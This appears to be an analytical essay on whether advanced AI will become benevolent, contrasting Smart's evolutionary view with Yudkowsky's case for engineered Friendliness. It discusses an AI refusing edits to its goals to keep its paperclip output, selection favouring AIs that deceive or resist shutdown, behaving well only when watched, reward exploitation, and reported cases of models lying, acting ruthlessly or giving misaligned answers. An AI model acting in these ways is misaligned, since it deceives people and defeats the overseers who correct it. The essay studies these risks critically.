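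Smart (2025) argues that minds need emotion to resolve the impasses that logic alone repeatedly reaches, because a mind that finds equally good reasons for two actions still has to prefer one. In his account, empathy makes the suffering of others count in that preference, shared ethics stabilises dealings within the group, and immunity deals with members that break the rules anyway. *AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) sets out a similar programme, arguing that ethics evolved to make cooperation stable and that AIs under competitive pressure will need the same thing.

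To build such a system, engineers would probably write a compact set of instructions, comparable to a genome, from which a much larger artificial brain could grow. They would then produce many variants, let them interact, and copy the ones that behaved well. They would probably also need other agents to find and disable dangerous variants. The biological analogy doesn't settle the choices they would face at each step. For example, if the test rewarded variants for cooperating with one another, the result might be AIs that were loyal to other AIs. Human empathy may also depend on details of the brain, such as its use of some of the same circuits to feel emotions and to understand other people's. Designers would need to know which details matter before they could copy them.

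Nature is also a doubtful model for safety. Smart himself describes the ethics that evolution produced as "deeply prosocial yet also deeply competitive". Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, point out that natural intelligence has never been safe, which is why nature and human societies have added many layers of defences. Immune systems attack whatever they don't recognise as part of the body, and sometimes attack the body itself. An artificial immune system would have to recognise people as something to protect.

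*Bounded Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between building tools for human goals and building autonomous beings with their own goals, and argues that beings very different from us will usually lack a common framework for agreeing on values. Smart wants autonomous beings. He expects self-improving AI to be a new form of life that is ethically aligned with us, or "at least with our sentience and complexity protecting and promoting values". An AI with those values could still judge that something other than humanity served them better.

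### Domestication and the debate over selection

By early 2026, Smart was describing a process already under way, in which people do much of the selecting. He says we are domesticating AI as our ancestors domesticated animals, because developers retire systems that are not "sufficiently symbiotic" when they cannot fix them. He adds that AIs increasingly audit other AIs for bias and deception, as immune cells check one another. He argues that rogue AIs will fail because they are "useless to the new network". But parasites thrive without being useful to their hosts, and Smart himself told Alex in 2021 that about a tenth of the human genome came from viruses.

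Smart also relies on a balance of power. He expects millions of personal AIs to resist a large central AI that overreaches, and the central AIs to neutralise any personal AI that turns malicious. However, he expects people to run many of their personal AIs in private clouds supplied by the major AI companies, so the same few companies could control both sides. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, also expects well-behaved AIs to form a defensive coalition. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he expects this because good AIs will all be good in the same way, while rogue AIs will differ from one another. That would make it easier for the good ones to combine, provided that AIs' ideas of goodness converge. Gabriel Alfour sharply disputed this convergence in a published dialogue with davidad.

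Smart has also discussed the long-term course of intelligence with Daniel Faggella on the podcast The Trajectory. The podcast's summary describes artificial general intelligence as a transition comparable to the emergence of cells or brains, with huge gains in modelling capacity, speed and agency. Those gains would make a machine more powerful, but the summary gives no reason to think they would make it kinder. In the series, Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. An intelligence might deserve to do so without keeping humans around, so judging it worthy would not establish that people would be safe.

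Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had used evolution to reach the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires individuals to vary, to pass on their traits, and to leave more or fewer copies because of those traits. Hendrycks argued that AI will meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, derive new ones from old ones, and keep those that win customers or wars. Competition also pushes companies and armies to give AI more control, because the cautious ones fall behind. Selection will tend to favor systems that are good at spreading, even if they spread by deceiving people or making themselves hard to switch off. Such systems would be selfish in the biological sense, which doesn't require malice.

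Hendrycks also considered the usual ways evolution produces cooperation, and concluded that they might not protect people. Animals help their relatives, but AIs would resemble one another more than they resembled us. Animals also return favours, but people might soon have little to offer AIs.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2024). They agree that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions, but they argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Dog breeders chose docile animals, and AI companies can likewise choose obedient systems, even in a fierce market, if that is what customers want. In a shorter piece with the same title, Boudry (2025) argues that the danger depends on whether a machine evolved through natural selection. *Selective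 Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient* makes a similar comparison, arguing that breeding shaped dogs to behave well in the settings they actually lived in.

The reply weakens Hendrycks's argument considerably, but it has limits. Breeders can select only for behaviour they observe, and an intelligent machine might behave well only while someone was watching. Some buyers will also want aggressive systems, as some people want guard dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AIs "go feral", competing and reproducing without human supervision, the danger to society could be grave. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a new paper on this debate, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels.

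Smart's talk of domestication aligns him with Boudry and Friederich, but his proposal for making AI safe undermines the comparison. He wants AI to vary and evolve as living things do, and he maintains that about 95% of any healthy complex system is outside central control. That would make AI's evolution less like domestication and more like natural selection in the wild, which Hendrycks and his critics agree is likely to favour selfishness. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* states that developers can train AI to be aligned, but that evolution does not produce that kind of selflessness. Smart's method would be safest if people kept control over which AIs reproduced, but he expects that control to shrink.

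### What is left for designers to do

If safety requires biological methods, a highly intelligent machine built without them could be dangerous. Smart would then be conceding a large point to Yudkowsky, that intelligence alone does not guarantee good behaviour. Both would agree that the outcome depends on what designers do, but they would still disagree about method. Smart wants designers to grow ethics through development and selection, while Yudkowsky wants them to specify and preserve the right goals.

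Smart partly withdraws the concession by predicting that designers will have little choice but to copy biology. He and Gupta write that the nature of our universe "is forcing leading AI designers" to do so more and more. If nobody can build very capable AI without biological methods, capable AI will come with safeguards. But if those methods are needed only for safety, a company could build a very capable system first and add the safeguards later, or not add them at all.

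The evidence so far suggests that AI can become capable before researchers make the biological discoveries Smart thought it would need. In January 2025, he wrote that researchers still had much to discover in neuroscience and genetics before truly self-improving AI could arrive, and he expected only incremental progress for the next ten years. About a year later, he announced that recursive self-improvement had begun, citing OpenAI's statement that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped debug its own training. He did not claim that anyone had made those biological discoveries in the meantime.

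Nor have designers shown much sign of being forced to copy biology. Erden (2025) writes that the shift in evolutionary theory brought about by evo-devo biology "has largely gone unnoticed by AI researchers". *Humans are alignment generators* describes one exception, the work of Softmax, a startup led by Emmett Shear. Softmax studies groups of AI agents in the hope that they will become aligned with one another before they become intelligent. Smart could also point out that artificial neural networks originally borrowed from the brain, and he counts deep learning as a step towards biology. But if ordinary deep learning is biological enough, then today's AI already meets his condition, and we cannot use the condition to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

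## Yudkowsky's argument that Friendliness has to be engineered

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was more confident than Smart has ever been that a superintelligence would be good. By 2001 he was arguing that a machine would be good only if its designers made it so, and he now doubts that they will learn how in time.

### The belief Yudkowsky gave up

In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom by email that if something really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind superintelligent beings. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

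Yudkowsky later reconstructed his reasoning from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had started from the possibility that life has no meaning, in which case all outcomes would be equally good. If *p* is the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and *B* is the benefit of building a superintelligence in that case, the expected benefit is *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero, so he thought he could ignore it. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what is valuable, so he concluded that the best plan was to build a mind that could work it out.

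The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky assumed that *B* was positive. He thought that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it, and that whatever compelled such a mind was also what people mean by "right". If a superintelligence could understand human values perfectly without sharing them, *B* might be enormously negative.

In a post on the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2004) called his earlier belief in inevitable benevolence a mistake and traced it to an argument he had won. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. That is false of humans, but in defending the link between intelligence and morality in people, he came to assume that it held for machines too. He had also treated intelligence as "a sacred mystery". He had thought he could try one promising algorithm after another, but he came to believe that a safe AI could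 use only algorithms whose workings he understood.

### Human motives and the range of possible minds

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the fullest version of the new argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008. The argument starts with genetics. If a biological adaptation needs ten genes and half the population has each gene, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour the whole adaptation. Complex machinery can evolve only if nearly every member of a species has its parts, which is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions. We therefore predict one another by imagining ourselves in the other's place.

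This method fails for minds that don't share the machinery, but people use it anyway. When the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told subjects stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, the subjects still tended to imagine it in human terms. People who correct this mistake can make a subtler one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an illustrator who draws an insect-like alien chasing a woman. Told that the alien would prefer other insects, the illustrator answers that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Anyone who expects advanced machines to develop empathy for people likewise has to explain why the machines would want to.

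Yudkowsky argued that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. This is a good argument against the claim that every advanced mind will be kind, since one exception would refute that claim, but it gives little reason to think that a particular AI will be unkind. Engineers don't pick minds at random, so the number of possible designs is little evidence of which ones they will build. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by urging readers to work on producing one particular system that they could justifiably expect to have good effects, rather than predict what "AIs" in general would do.

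### A paperclip maker beside a town

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky once put a short version to the economist Bryan Caplan, who agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

By 2004, Yudkowsky was using the example of an AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose this AI runs a factory beside a town and could expand onto the town's land. The table gives made-up forecasts of yearly output as the AI learns more.

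| What the AI learns | Output if it leaves the town alone | Output if it takes the land | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land is suitable for a factory | 1 million | 3 million | Takes the land |
| The residents would suffer terribly | 1 million | 3 million | Takes the land |
| The residents would fight back and wreck most of the machines | 1 million | 0.5 million | Leaves the town alone |
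| How to prevent them from fighting back | 1 million | 2.9 million | Takes the land |

The AI may understand the residents' suffering better than any psychologist, but this doesn't change its choices. It ranks its options by the number of paperclips they produce, and the suffering doesn't affect that number. Facts can show an agent which action serves its goal, but they don't give it a new goal unless it already has some reason to care about them. For a time the AI treats the residents considerately, but only because they can still reduce its output.

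Suppose someone offers to change the AI's code so that it cares about the residents. The AI predicts that it would then leave the town alone and make 1 million paperclips a year instead of 2.9 million, so it refuses. Yudkowsky made the same point about himself. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

Some critics thought Friendly AI impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any code that constrained it. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. An AI with good goals would keep them as firmly as an AI with bad goals would keep its own, provided it made no mistakes when it rewrote itself. He suggested that it might check each change by formal proof, as engineers did for chips with 155 million transistors.

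The example assumes an agent that has one fixed goal and can predict the effects of changing itself. People, however, pick up new values from friends and experience, often without choosing to. An AI might also have a mix of goals that shift as it learns, and they could move towards kindness or away from it. So the argument shows that knowledge alone need not make an agent kind, but it doesn't show that every agent's goals are permanent.

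### What the designers would have to get right

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, divided the task of building a Friendly AI into three problems. Designers need an AI that makes the right decisions ("content"), that can learn what the right decisions are ("acquisition"), and that wants to learn them ("structure"). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. An AI with the right structure would treat its programmers' mistakes as errors to fix, so the programmers wouldn't have to foresee every situation. In theory, they might not even need a formal account of morality. They could answer the AI's questions about real and hypothetical cases, and it would generalise from the answers.

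Yudkowsky wanted designers to make pessimistic assumptions, just as an engineer plans a toll bridge for far more traffic than an accountant would count on. He wanted them to assume that the AI might go from human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, and that nobody would be able to switch it off. Designers would therefore have to avoid any irrecoverable error in the first version to surpass people. Yudkowsky thought this case was the most likely one, but he argued for planning for it even if it was unlikely, because a 0.1% chance of losing six billion people is as bad, in expectation, as the certain loss of six million.

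Yudkowsky's main worry by 2004 was choosing the goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he thought that keeping a goal stable in a self-modifying AI was "relatively straightforward" in theory, but that finding a goal that wouldn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity was much harder. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One built around a reward button might fill it with ever-larger records of its own reward.

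Yudkowsky's proposal for what a successful AI should do starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. It should act where those wishes agree, and be much quicker to prevent things than to impose them. If the wishes were too confused to predict, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

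Yudkowsky's answer to the question of whose values an AI should follow is attractive, but it doesn't explain how to build such an AI. He called the process that would turn a person's brain state into that person's deeper wishes "something complicated" and didn't specify it. He warned that arguing about what a Friendly AI should do was easy and distracting, and useless without a technical solution.

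### Hibbard on learned values and regulation

Hibbard thought machines should learn their values. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic emotions of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky replied that such a system could work throughout testing and fail afterwards, because a weak AI can get smiling faces only by pleasing people, while a superintelligence could manufacture them. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's analogy with a badly trained image classifier didn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. By 2004 he had also revised the scheme so that people's expressions of agreement would help teach the machine what happiness was.

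AI companies now use a method similar to Hibbard's proposal. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores to train the first. The method has made AI much more helpful, which counts in Hibbard's favour. It has also produced models that flatter users and exploit flaws in the scoring, which is a mild form of the failure Yudkowsky described.

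Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, also objected on political grounds. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by companies and governments, which would give the AIs goals such as profit and military power. Only a public movement and a regulator, he argued, could make those organisations protect everyone's interests. SIAI's guidelines left terms such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could interpret them as it liked.

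In a reply on the same list, Yudkowsky (2003) admitted that the theory was incomplete and that not having the full specification was alarming. But he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong people. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who didn't would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they intended. He thought regulation wouldn't help, because he couldn't write rules that would keep a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem. He also expected that officials couldn't tell from a design whether an AI was safe.

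Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems and what they would cost. Yudkowsky's reply also depends heavily on a single AI taking off suddenly. If several companies improve AI over years, who controls it matters a great deal, and Yudkowsky conceded that he might then regard the dispute as "ordinary politics". He has since turned to governments himself, but he asks them for a ban. To enforce one, officials would have to find and stop the projects building the AI, but they wouldn't have to judge its morality.

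### Goertzel on the missing argument

Seven years later, Goertzel, SIAI's former director of research, complained that the institute had never properly argued its case. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, had to reconstruct the argument himself:

1. Someone builds an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design.
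2. It probably has a hard takeoff.
3. The result is probably one of the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep people around.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

Yudkowsky had already warned against dismissing such chains by counting the same doubt several times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can improve itself rapidly and, if it can, each of three further steps is 90% likely. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. Someone who applies the 50% doubt at each of the three steps, instead of once, gets only 9%.

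This doesn't answer Goertzel, who doubted more than one premise. The third is especially weak as he states it, because it treats the AI as a random draw from the space of minds. The chapter on global risk gives a better reason for concern when it warns that researchers may assemble a working AI without understanding why it works and wrongly expect it to be friendly. How likely that is to end in disaster depends on how people build AI, and can't be determined from the size of the space of minds.

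### Chalmers on intelligence and morality

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the case for a possible intelligence explosion in numbered premises. He argued that we need to understand how intelligence relates to value to judge whether the explosion would be good or bad. David Hume held that reason serves whatever desires a person already has, which fits the orthogonality thesis. Immanuel Kant held that reason itself supports morality, and if he was right, a sufficiently rational machine might become moral.

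Derek Parfit gave an example that supports Kant's side. He imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. The man makes no factual mistake, but he still seems irrational. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips might see that its goal was absurd.

For that hope to hold, the machine would also have to act on the moral truth once it had found it, and morality would have to favour keeping people alive and free. A paperclip maker that ignored morality might be irrational, but it would be just as able to take the town's land. Philosophers still disagree about Kant's claim, so relying on it would be risky.

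### Yudkowsky's present view

Yudkowsky no longer expects engineers to solve the problem in time. He said on the Hard Fork podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to people tends to wipe them out "on purpose or as a side effect". According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, his central claim is that humanity lacks the technology to align powerful AI systems with its values. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he describes people without good ideas pursuing their mediocre ones "until the world ends".

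He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of what they say but considers the book's claims stronger than its arguments support. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* notes that they often rely on parables, but acknowledges that nobody can yet know how a superintelligence would work. The criticism seems fair, because it is much easier to show that AI won't be safe automatically than to show that every attempt to make it safe will fail.

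### AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Companies train today's leading models to predict human text and then to behave well. Both stages supply human values, so these models can't show whether kindness emerges unaided. They also don't test Yudkowsky's plan to design an AI from a theory of its goals, since no such theory exists. In the 2006 chapter, he compared early faith in neural networks to alchemy. He underestimated how capable the networks would become, but his fear that researchers would build AI without understanding it has largely come true.

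Experiments on emergent misalignment show how poorly developers can predict what a model will learn. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's character as well as about code.

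A team at OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the damage. If good traits are linked, training may spread good behaviour as easily as bad. But the links come from human writing, in which people who cheat in one way often cheat in others, so the result doesn't show that intelligence produces goodness.

The repair also depended on the researchers being able to retrain the model. Yudkowsky's argument is about a system powerful enough to stop them, and nobody has built one yet.

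Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs found that Anthropic's Claude was "ruthless" when running simulated businesses, while OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Davidad blames a training method called inoculation prompting, in which Anthropic tells the model that it is in a test where breaking the rules is fine. He thinks this taught Claude to treat tests as games. If he is right, Anthropic taught it this unintentionally. The simulations harmed nobody, though, so they are weak evidence about what Claude would do in a real business.

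The most optimistic reading of recent models is davidad's. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 70% in 2022 and now puts it below 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He had become more worried when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, because it showed that a machine could gain ability without human values. But he thinks language models have something like a scale from good to evil, and that learning from human text starts them slightly on the good side. In his view, training on written principles moves them further toward good, but rewarding them for passing automatic checks moves them back, which is how he explains why OpenAI's o3 model often lies. He also expects the market to help, since misaligned products don't sell.

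His explanation fits the emergent misalignment results, but his evidence that models are becoming wise is much weaker. It comes mainly from his own conversations with them, and he admits he can't pass it on to others. A model trained to give answers people approve of would sound wise whether or not it had good goals. Market pressure discourages only the deception that customers notice.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised a harder problem. If an AI betrays its user in one long task out of a thousand, it will do so about a thousand times in a million tasks. Davidad proposes having many agents work together, drawn from different models and cultures, so that no single agent's betrayal matters. That works only if the agents fail in different ways, and they may share many flaws because companies train them on much of the same text.
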